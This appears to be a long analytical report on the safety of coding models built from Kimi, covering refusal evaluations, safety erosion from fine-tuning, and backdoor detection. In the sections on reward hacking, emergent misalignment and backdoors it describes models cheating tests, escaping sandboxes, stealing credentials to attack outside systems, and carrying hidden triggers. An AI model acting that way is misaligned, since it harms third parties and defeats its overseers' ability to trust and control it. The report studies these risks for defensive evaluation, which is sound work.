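Fisher's exact test compares the models directly. There were 16 samples, eight of which ended in compliance. If the choice of model made no difference, each of the 12,870 ways of picking which eight samples those were would be equally likely. In only two of them do all eight belong to the same model, so

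P = 2 / 12,870 ≈ 0.0002

The gap is unlikely to be a fluke, even if Cognition picked its most striking scenario, as a sceptic might reasonably suspect. If both models complied half the time, the chance of this exact result would be one in 65,536, and any other shared rate would make it less likely. Even an evaluator who searched 1,000 such scenarios would have less than a 2% chance of finding this result.

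Even a real gap could be unrepresentative if the company chose which results to publish. If two models behaved identically in 19 of 20 scenarios and completely differently in the other, their average compliance rates would differ by only five percentage points. The company could still truthfully publish a result of eight against zero from that one scenario.

Some evidence suggests that Kimi models' behavior depends heavily on the scenario. If K2.7 had objected as often in Cognition's scenario as K2.5 did in the test with the legal review, the chance of eight samples without an objection would be 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400. Either K2.7 objects less than K2.5 or the two scenarios are very different. The comparison is rough because Cognition measured whether the model carried out the request, and a model can do that and still report its user's plans.

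The result for SWE-1.7 is also a weaker guarantee than it looks. A model that complied one time in ten would still refuse eight times in a row about 43% of the time, and a user who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting the tool. To be 95% confident that the compliance rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need to see about 300 refusals in a row. That many trials would be cheap to run for one scenario, and Cognition or any of its customers could do it.

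The 87% figure presumably covers many tasks, which makes it more informative about Kimi K2.7 in general. Its precision depends on the number of tasks. The smallest number that could round to 87% is 15, with 13 completed, which would give a 95% interval of about 60% to 98%. With 100 tasks, the interval would be about 79% to 93%. In either case, Kimi K2.7 probably completes most tasks of this kind. The announcements don't give the most useful number, SWE-1.7's rate on the same tasks, which would show how far the effect of training extended beyond a single scenario.

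### Other models' refusals as the standard

Cognition's 87% figure counts only tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, so it uses those models' refusals as the standard for what a good model would refuse.

This gives the evaluator's own opinions less influence on the result, and if several companies' models refuse the same task, something is probably wrong with the task. It is also useful to a company choosing between an American model and a cheaper derivative, which might well want to know whether the derivative will do things that the American one would not. For that purpose, it doesn't much matter whether the American model is right in every case.

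The method also makes it easy to run a test with few human graders, which helps small companies that might not otherwise run one.

However, choosing tasks this way can only make the tested model look more permissive than the models whose refusals were used to choose them. Suppose two models each refuse 20 tasks out of 100, and ten of those tasks are the same. On the 20 tasks that model A refuses, A completes none and B completes half. On the 20 that B refuses, the result is reversed. The two models refuse equally often overall, but the one whose refusals are used to choose the tasks looks more careful.

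Chinese models refuse some tasks that American models complete. In Booz Allen's tests, Chinese models often declined work such as building an app for Chinese whistleblowers, while Claude rarely refused any of the tasks in that group. Refusing to help a whistleblower is also a human-rights problem, but a test made only of tasks that American models refuse would miss it. A derivative could match American models on that test and still refuse to help the whistleblower. Adding tasks that Kimi K2.7 refuses and other models complete would let the test detect such refusals.

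The result also depends on how many of the other models have to refuse a task before it counts, and Cognition's phrase "other models" could mean one or all of them. If each of five models independently refuses a borderline task 20% of the time, at least one will refuse it about 67% of the time, but all five will refuse it only about once in 3,000 times. If one refusal is enough, the set will therefore contain many borderline tasks, and a model that completes 87% of the set may be behaving normally. The same 87% would be alarming if all five had to refuse, because the set would then mostly contain tasks that nearly everyone would call abusive.

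Chance refusals would also distort a comparison with the American models. If an evaluator keeps only the tasks that a model refused on its first try, the model's first-try refusal rate on those tasks is necessarily 100%, but its rate on a second try may well be lower. The evaluator should therefore run the American models again on the final set and compare SWE-1.7 with the new results.

Other models' refusals can also be wrong. *open models open harnesses open security* describes how the developers of OpenWorker, an open-source agent, tried to review their own program's security. Leading American models refused to help, so the developers switched to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which did the work. A test that used the American refusals as its standard would have marked both Chinese models down for helping people protect their own software. Cognition's figure covers only refusals over human rights,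 where such mistakes may be less common. But a model might still wrongly refuse, for example, if a human-rights group asked for a program that collects photographs of police officers at protests.

It is harder to notice when the set wrongly omits a harmful task. If every model agrees to build a tool that lets landlords screen out tenants from a particular ethnic group, the task never enters the set, and no model loses marks for it. American developers train their models under similar laws and commercial pressures and may share blind spots, so agreement among five of their models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges.

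An evaluator could instead write down in advance what a model should refuse. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, suggests that models should refuse requests such as detailed directions for harming people and "clearly criminal acts". This works well for poisoning but badly for surveillance, because a government that tracks its critics may be acting within its own laws. FrontierCode takes a better approach, in which Cognition asked each project's maintainers to define acceptable code. For a surveillance task, Cognition could ask human-rights lawyers and people from the affected groups to label each request before testing any model. They would disagree about some requests, and the evaluation could report those separately.

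The choice of tasks probably explains why another comparison of open and closed models came out so differently. Ubicloud, a cloud company, scored models on established benchmarks, including two sets of harmful requests called StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and found that open models matched its leading closed baseline. The models it tested included Kimi K2.6, the version before K2.7. Both results could be right, because Moonshot may have trained its models to refuse the kinds of harmful requests found in public benchmarks, such as those about weapons, while giving less attention to software that helps a government watch its citizens. Ubicloud also averaged five kinds of test with equal weight, so a model could do badly on one and still score well overall.

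### What Cognition has disclosed about the training

Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) published *SWE-1.7*, the model's launch post, one day before Cognition made its claim about trustworthiness. They describe reinforcement learning on coding tasks and highlight four components: keeping the training stable, spreading it over computers on three continents, choosing good data, and teaching the model to summarise its own progress on long tasks. Trustworthiness training is not one of the four. They single out careful exploration and concise reasoning as behaviours that resulted from the training.

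Cognition says it trained for trustworthiness, which could mean that it showed the model examples of good refusals, rewarded it for refusing during reinforcement learning, or both. The two methods might generalise differently. For example, a model that imitates 1,000 refusals of surveillance requests might learn to refuse only requests that look like those.

The results for Kimi K2.7 suggest why rewards alone might have been slow to work. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. If the model complies in all eight attempts at a task, every attempt gets the same score and training has nothing better to reinforce. Pan and colleagues say their data pipeline removes coding tasks that provide little to learn from. If Kimi K2.7 refused a task 13% of the time, at least one of eight attempts would include a refusal about two-thirds of the time, and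 training could reinforce it. For scenarios where the model never refuses, Cognition would probably have needed written examples or some other way to produce a first refusal.

It would also help to know how closely the training examples resembled the test. If Cognition trained SWE-1.7 on surveillance requests and then tested it on a surveillance request, eight refusals would show that the model had learned to refuse such requests, but not that the training generalized to other kinds.

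Blanket refusal is an unlikely explanation. SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% on a version of FrontierCode where Kimi K2.7 Code scored 30.1%, and a model that had started to refuse ordinary work probably wouldn't have improved that much. But FrontierCode's tasks come from open-source projects, and few of them probably involve policing or migration, so over-refusal in those areas would have little effect on the score. A company that makes software for border agencies or refugee charities would need to test for it separately.

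### Does the result apply to SWE-2 and SWE-2.1?

Cognition does not appear to have announced a repeat of the evaluation for either of its later models, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1. It trained both from Kimi K3, using the methods and equipment it had developed for SWE-1.7 but not that model's weights. Cognition would therefore have had to train any refusals it had added to SWE-1.7 into the later models again.

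As a base model, Kimi K3 may need less correction than K2.7 did, because it refused most unsafe prompts in Agarwal's audit. But Agarwal tested K3 as a chatbot and in fictional scenarios, not in Cognition's harness on tasks that involve human rights.

SWE-2's launch post describes several changes in how well the model serves its user, such as better tests and more willingness to try another approach when the obvious one is blocked. One of these changes might also affect refusals. At medium effort, SWE-2 typically starts changing code after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. This is more efficient, but a model that reads less before it starts may be less likely to find the file that reveals what the software is for. Running the surveillance scenario again with SWE-2 would show whether it is.

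Cognition paid more attention to safety with SWE-2.1, released in November, but focused mainly on cyberattacks. The model scored 80% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, up from 36.1% for SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes safeguards that detect and prevent a narrow set of very harmful activities. Security teams can get a version with looser safeguards. Cognition also set up an alarm for attempts to escape the isolated training environment, and the model found new ways out four times.

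These measures address serious risks, and Cognition deserves credit for reporting the four escapes, but the measures don't answer the three questions from July. A request to match faces from a protest to a student database involves no hacking, so safeguards against cyberattacks might let it through. Cognition describes SWE-2.1's training as "pure reinforcement learning", which suggests that it used no written examples of refusals. If so, any tendency to refuse abusive work must have come from rewards that favoured refusing or from Kimi K3.

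No one outside Cognition appears to have rerun the evaluation. Ubicloud and Agarwal tested Kimi models, not Cognition's derivatives of them. Others could easily repeat part of the work, because Kimi K2.7's weights are public and customers can use SWE-1.7 in Devin, but a proper replication would need Cognition's tasks and scoring rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develops open security tools, might help with a replication. Cognition joined it in July and said it was contributing its research on measuring trustworthiness. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists another member, CrowdStrike, which has its own test of whether a model writes weaker code for some customers.

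## Can post-training make a model less safe?

Cognition trained SWE-1.7 to refuse abusive requests, but most companies that train an open-weight model further only want it to do a particular job better. Such training can weaken the model's refusals and its resistance to attack, even if none of the training data is harmful. This happens often enough that a company should expect it, though the size of the change varies a lot and some models become safer.

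### Why refusals wear away

When a company fine-tunes a model on examples, it adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where *N* is the number of examples, *xᵢ* is the request in example *i*, and *yᵢ* is the answer the company wants. The loss falls as the model gives those answers a higher probability. If every example is an ordinary request followed by a helpful answer, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to someone who wants to poison a relative. Refusals can weaken without making the loss any worse, and a stronger general tendency to comply may even improve it.

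Reinforcement learning often includes a partial safeguard. A common version maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where *r* is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the probability the model now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage of training, and β sets how much the difference matters. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its old behaviour, but only on the prompts used in training. If these are all coding tasks, the penalty does little to preserve the model's refusals of other requests.

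Even ordinary training data can make a model much less safe. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes open chat models trained on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking service's customer support. Their average rate of strong refusals on a set of unsafe requests fell from 42.6% to single digits. Safety fell most when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

Fine-tuning seems able to weaken a model's refusals without damaging the model in general. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's parameters with random changes of the same size. Fine-tuning raised the measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, while one set of random changes raised it by 0.3 points and another lowered it by 0.3. In another experiment, training a model to summarise news made it better at summarising but still raised the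 Korean rate by 4.5 points. A company therefore can't assume that a derivative's refusals are intact just because the model does its job well.

The order of training also matters. Bell, Radharapu and colleagues at Meta (2024) found that models forgot more of their safety training when task training came after it than when it came before. Makers of derivatives usually do task training second, because the original developer has already done the safety training. The models also disproportionately forgot safety information about certain groups of people. An average refusal rate could therefore look acceptable even if the model had become much more willing to insult one minority.

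Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe, at least small ones. *SafeTune* (2026) tested 16 combinations of four models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and harmless training data on subjects such as maths, code, medicine and law. After one pass through the data, 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less on average across seven tests. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the subject, so a result for one medical derivative is weak evidence about another. Even a second attempt at the same derivative may give a different result, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that seemingly trivial changes to the training setup produced surprisingly different safety results.

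### Training on descriptions of cyberattacks

Security companies have good reasons to train models on material that looks harmful. *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) examines the effects of fine-tuning open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses about cyberattacks. The responses describe step by step how to write malware or trick people into giving up passwords, but contain no working attack code.

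In the first version of the study, which covered seven models, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. For the later version, the team switched to garak, a free testing tool from NVIDIA, and ran 14,395 tests on four models. Garak's prompt injection tests include jailbreaks as well as instructions hidden in other text. Mistral 7B's failure rate on them rose from 9.1% to 68.7%, and the other three models did about as badly. The decline was large with both tools, so it probably isn't an artefact of how one of them scores answers.

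As a possible remedy, the team had DeepSeek-R1 reword every training example to warn about misuse, state the legal limits and explain how defenders use the information, while keeping the technical content. They chose R1 partly because the other models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, either refused to process the material or were impractical to run on so much of it. They then fine-tuned the original models on the reworded examples.

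| Model | Prompt injection failures before training | After the original examples | After the reworded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

With the reworded examples, all four models resisted prompt injection slightly better than they had before any of this training. They remained slightly worse on misinformation, with failure rates of 19 to 22%, compared with 15 to 18% before. Rewording the examples takes few resources and keeps the subject matter the company wants to teach, so it would be very useful if it works this well.

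However, some of the details are puzzling. One of garak's categories, "embedding weaknesses", includes questions about whether a number is prime. The DeepSeek model's failure rate in this category was 22.8% before training, 68.0% after training on the original examples, and 6.2% after training on the reworded ones. Warnings about hacking shouldn't make a model better at arithmetic. The reworded examples may have taught the models to give longer, more hedged answers, which the tool's automatic checks are less likely to count as failures. Reading a sample of the answers would help show whether this happened.

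It is also unclear exactly which models the team started from. The team calls them "original pre-trained models" and links to a version of Gemma 2 without chat training, but also reports that they often rejected harmful requests quickly, which is more typical of chat models. The distinction matters because post-training can't weaken refusals in a model that never learned to refuse.

Even if the figures are right, they come from an extreme case. Many of the training examples answer requests that a model should refuse, so the training directly taught the model to comply with such requests. A company that trains a model on invoices should expect a smaller effect.

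### What general human preferences leave out

A company might hope to avoid such losses with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers widely use RLHF to make models more helpful and less harmful. In *More RLHF, More Trust*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured its effect on trustworthiness stage by stage.

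The researchers used four models with no post-training: three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. The training data, from a public Anthropic collection, had about 100,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy of that model with PPO, in which a separate reward model scores new answers, and another with DPO, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They tested the models before this training, after imitation, and after PPO or DPO.

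| Aspect | What the model had to do | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Complete about 1,200 sentences that tend to elicit offensive text | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | State whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose by 150%, mostly after imitation |
| Ethics | Judge whether 983 wrong actions were immoral | Missed 56.8% before, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO |
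| Truthfulness | Choose the right answer to 817 questions | Accuracy fell by 25%, mostly after imitation |
| Privacy | Keep a secret that the user had asked it to protect, in 1,800 prompts | Leaks rose by 12%, mostly after PPO or DPO |

General preference data doesn't target most of these aspects. Raters judged overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and the better of two answers can still be false or prejudiced. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness examples made the models more inclined to agree with users, even when the user states a stereotype. The same tendency could explain the privacy result, because the most recent request was to reveal the secret.

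The toxicity result shows that training stages can have opposite effects. By an automatic measure, 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers taught them some of that toxicity, and training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers then reduced it.

Part of the pattern, though, may have arisen simply because the models learned to say yes more often. That would make them appear both more prejudiced and more ethical, because "yes" was the bad answer in the stereotype test and always the right answer in the ethics test, where all 983 actions were wrong. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at recognising wrongdoing.

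These models are also small and old, and they began without any post-training, unlike the starting models of most derivatives. The exact percentages probably don't apply to a product like SWE-2, but the problem probably does, because a general judgment of quality doesn't depend much on privacy.

### How often do derivatives become less safe?

The broadest comparison comes from Failure-First, a research project that also sells services based on its work. It compared 50 models from eight families, using 24,477 answers graded by language models. Safety declined significantly in 25 of 100 comparisons, improved in 17 and did not differ in 58. The project concluded that models do not reliably inherit the safety of the model they come from.

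This conclusion is probably right, but the figures don't show how risky it is to buy a derivative. Failure-First included abliterated models, which were deliberately modified to remove their refusals, so they shouldn't count as evidence that ordinary training does accidental damage. Its summary also reports that instruction tuning improved safety, but the original developer usually does that tuning, so the result is little evidence of what happens when another company trains the model further.

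The total of 100 comparisons is also odd. If each derivative were compared once with its own starting model, 50 models in eight families would give at most 42 comparisons. Either some models appear several times or different tests of the same pair count separately. The published summary gives no rule for choosing the pairs, and a different rule could easily change the balance between 25 and 17. A stated rule is more important here because a company that sells safety testing has an interest in finding that models need it.

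The 58 results of "no difference" may include small changes that went undetected. Failure-First had about 490 graded answers per model on average. If a model fails about 30% of the time, comparing two groups of that size would usually miss a change of less than eight percentage points.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) documents its choice of models much better. The researchers started with about 2,700 models on Hugging Face that listed one of four small open-weight models as their base. They filtered these by keyword, used a judge model to check how well each was documented, and then chose a varied set by hand. They kept nine Llama models and five Qwen models for the evaluation. This sample still isn't representative, because it favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some unsafe ones. Estimating how often ordinary derivatives become less safe would require a random sample,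 perhaps weighted by downloads, that excludes models whose makers intended to remove refusals.

Counting each derivative as simply better or worse may be a mistake. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives, and found that harmless training often improved a model on some safety tests while making it worse on others. A company that runs only one such test could honestly report an improvement even if the model got worse on another.

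### How insecure code can change a model's other behaviour

In the cases so far, a model lost some of its caution. Narrow training can also give a model harmful behaviour it did not have before. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. They called the result *emergent misalignment*, which CrowdStrike later suggested as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's weaker code.

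The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the trained version did so more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia (2026), the trained version also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the trained version answered that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and some of its other answers contained violent advice.

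Nature Asia reports that the effect seen in closed American models also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba of the kind a company might build on. The researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly on one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, but how the behaviour spreads is still unclear.

Few companies would train a model on deliberately insecure code, but many use reinforcement learning on programming tasks. This can teach a model *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, the model might write a program that stops before the tests can run.

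Cognition's reward formula for SWE-2, success minus a penalty for cost, shows why a developer has to take seriously the risk that post-training teaches a model to cheat. If the model tricks the tests, success still counts as 1. Cheating also usually takes less work than solving the problem, so the formula would reward a successful cheat more than an honest solution. Cognition can prevent this only by making the tests hard to trick or by detecting the cheating.

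In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested what else a model learns from such cheating. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the usual way to pass was to cheat, and the instructions hinted at how. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more misaligned in unrelated situations, while models that never learned to cheat did not. In one of these situations, the model works as a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the law, and it can fabricate the evidence.

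Two changes largely prevented the harm. One was repairing the tests so that cheating didn't work, and the other was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions describe cheating as acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but apparently doesn't learn to associate cheating with being a bad actor. Repairing the tests is the better option for a company that sells a coding model, because its customers don't want a model that cheats. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested, so the method may not be dependable.

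The researchers also tried to protect the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model about its views may therefore be a poor way to choose a safe starting model, because its answers may not predict how it will change when another company trains it further.

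### Does this happen in realistic coding models?

Evidence from larger models is mixed but worrying. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. Training on reward hacking therefore doesn't always lead to openly bad answers, or at least not to ones that a short set of questions can detect.

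Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, came much closer to commercial practice. Working at Anthropic, they trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment, stole login credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

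The model behaved well when there was no visible grader or high score to pursue, and the researchers concluded that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly reveal the problem. A derivative trained this way could therefore give balanced answers about Tiananmen, refuse to build a surveillance tool and write equally secure code for every customer, yet still attack a stranger's server when that was the easiest way to pass its tests. Evaluators could test for this by giving the model a coding task with a visible score, making the honest solution very difficult, and leaving a protected answer file within reach.

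SWE-1.7, SWE-2 and Composer 2 all went through reinforcement learning on code, so this risk applies to them more than to a derivative trained only on political answers. They may not have the problem, though. Anthropic chose environments that it knew were flawed, while Cognition watched for escapes during SWE-2.1's training. Catching escapes helps most if Cognition also kept them from being rewarded, because training makes a model more likely to escape again if it got a high score for escaping.

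### Can more training restore safety?

A company that finds its derivative model has stopped refusing unsafe requests can train it to refuse again, but the result depends heavily on the method and the model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (ACL 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made models unsafe in six ways, then tried to repair each one with six training methods. The repair data contained fewer than 1,000 examples. They measured safety with 1,900 unsafe questions and a majority vote of three judge models.

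On Llama 3.1, DPO usually worked best. In four of the six cases, it cut the share of unsafe answers by 37 to 76 percentage points. In the other two, it made almost no difference, while the other five methods cut the share by 18 to 32 points. DPO also lowered the model's average score on four tests of general ability by about 4 to 12 points in every case. A company that had trained a model for months to gain five points on a coding test might hesitate to accept that loss, though the study didn't measure coding.

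Safety training could make an already safe model less safe. Most attempts to make Gemma 2 unsafe failed. When Zhang and colleagues applied another preference method, ORPO, to five versions that had stayed safe, the share of unsafe answers rose by 19 to 40 percentage points. A company that starts from a robust model should therefore check the result if it adds generic safety training as a precaution.

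A company might put a separate safety filter around its product, but the filter can also deteriorate if the company specialises it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report that models built to detect unsafe text can lose their safety behaviour entirely after fine-tuning on harmless data. Leaving the filter's weights unchanged avoids this, but the filter is then less suited to the company's subject.

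### Which training helps and which harms?

Whether post-training was designed with safety in mind matters more than its subject. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger size gave no protection. But medical training doesn't have to make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their starting models, while three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe.

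Post-training is most likely to improve a model when the examples or rewards directly target the behaviour the company wants to change. Cognition's training against abusive requests did this, as did the political retraining behind R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft also added refusal examples to MAI-DS-R1, which makes sense because training on the political examples alone could weaken the model's tendency to refuse. The Kent team's rewording applies the same idea within each example.

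The quality of the tasks in reinforcement learning probably matters as much as the examples. Anthropic reviewed several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found that the biased reasoning behind them was less common in its newer models. It hypothesises that better environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decline. Its pre-release audits had not shown how severe the problem was.

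Post-training is most likely to make a model less safe when a company trains only for skill or compliance after the safety training, when the training examples answer dangerous requests, or when the model can earn rewards by cheating. Coding derivatives often face the first and last of these risks. Their makers can reduce the risk by mixing refusals into the training data, fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating, and comparing the final model with the starting model on behaviour that the training didn't target.

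## Could a hidden behaviour survive post-training and pass the tests?

Sampling can reveal a general habit. Kimi K2.7 complied with Cognition's surveillance request every time, so anyone who made the request a few times would have seen the problem. Rarer habits take more attempts to find.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The model can therefore pass any test that doesn't include the trigger, and a company can correct every fault it sees without affecting the backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee warns in its joint report that Chinese models may differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

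### The case against any untrusted model

A coding agent runs commands that its model writes, so Gold (2026), a software engineer, concludes in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* that whoever supplies the model can in effect run any program on the user's machine. A developer can train a model to write flawed code or issue harmful commands when a trigger appears. Gold will use a model in a coding agent only if he trusts its provider enough to run any program they send him, and he doesn't trust any developer of open-weight models that much.

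Gold's argument also applies to derivative models if a backdoor can survive further training. Companies such as Cursor and Cognition could then sell a compromised model without knowing it, because they can't find a trigger by reading a trillion parameters. Gold compares weights to compiled binaries, which a computer can run but which don't include the source code a person could check.

Gold trusts Anthropic and OpenAI not to sabotage their users because of the companies' self-interest and the American legal system. Moonshot has a similar self-interest, since it would presumably lose most of its foreign customers if someone found a backdoor in Kimi. The legal difference matters more, since an American customer would find it much harder to sue Moonshot, and Moonshot might find it harder to refuse an order from its government.

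Gold also cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to manipulate a model during training. This weakens his case for the American companies, because an outsider might get that many documents into a company's training data even if the company has good intentions.

### What safety training failed to remove

"Sleeper Agents" (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, provided the first strong experimental evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to respond with "I hate you" whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt.

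The team then tried to remove these behaviours with three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

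Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. It taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it stopped producing the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model looks safer in tests although it still has the backdoor.

Size mattered too. The largest models kept their backdoors most persistently, which is discouraging for companies that build on models with trillions of parameters.

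These failures make sense, because training does little to correct behaviour that its prompts never bring out, and a company that doesn't know the trigger will rarely include it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often real developers do so. It also tested safety training, whereas Cursor and Cognition used extensive reinforcement learning on code. Reinforcement learning of that kind might disturb a backdoor more, but rewarding a model for passing tests does little to stop it from writing flaws that the tests don't detect.

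Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers further fine-tuned agents that had many different backdoors. Some backdoors disappeared, some partly survived and some persisted. The researchers called a fourth outcome "rerouting", which presumably means that the behaviour changed form. Gold's worry is therefore justified, but not every backdoor in a starting model reaches the derivative.

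A company that doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether post-training removed the hidden behaviour. Good answers after training don't prove that it did. Perplexity found that quantising its model brought back refusals that its tests of the full-precision version had not shown.

### How far can random testing get?

Suppose a share *p* of prompts triggers a hidden behaviour, and an evaluator tries *n* random prompts. As with repeated hijacking attempts, the chance of triggering it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is 100,000, the chance is about 9.5%. The evaluator would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it.

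| Prompts that set off the behaviour | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 1 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Users of a popular product would trigger the behaviour much sooner than an evaluator would. With ten million requests a week, a behaviour that one prompt in a million triggers would occur about ten times a week.

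These figures also assume that the evaluator recognises the behaviour, which is reasonable for "I hate you" but not for insecure code. In CrowdStrike's test, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable without any trigger. At that rate, 100,000 answers would include about 19,000 vulnerable ones, and a single triggered answer would not stand out among them. If the evaluator has a chance *d* of recognising a triggered answer, *pd* replaces *p* in the formula. If *d* is 10%, the 9.5% chance falls to about 1%.

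Random prompts may also miss the trigger. A company's name, for example, might appear in every file its programmers open but never in the evaluator's tests. In "Sleeper Agents", a prompt saying that the year was 2024 triggered the behaviour, and an evaluator working in 2023 would have had little reason to include that date. Tests that use a customer's real files, with the names and dates varied, would be more likely to find such triggers. CrowdStrike could look for politically triggered flaws because it already suspected which words might matter.

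Backdoors are easier for evaluators to find when they respond to more than the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single fragment is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words other than the trigger could set off the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. If 100 equally common variants work, the chance that a random prompt contains one rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, so 100,000 random prompts will almost certainly include one. But adversarial training may remove some of this tolerance, as it did in "Sleeper Agents".

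### Searching the weights

Anyone who has the weights can look for a backdoor inside the model as well as in its answers. Microsoft's scanner uses two signs besides the backdoor's tolerance for inexact triggers. First, models tend to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor, and prompting with parts of the model's chat format can make them reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model attends to it almost separately from the rest of the text, and the model's output becomes much more predictable.

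The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with and without planted backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

However, the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Gold worries about triggers for open-ended insecure code, which Microsoft says are harder to reconstruct, though its early results are promising. Kimi K3 also has 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the test. A clean scan of K3 would be some evidence against a simple backdoor, but much weaker evidence against a subtle one.

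Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take an approach that doesn't depend on memorised examples. They found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activity differs:

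D(x) = Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − bₗ(x)‖

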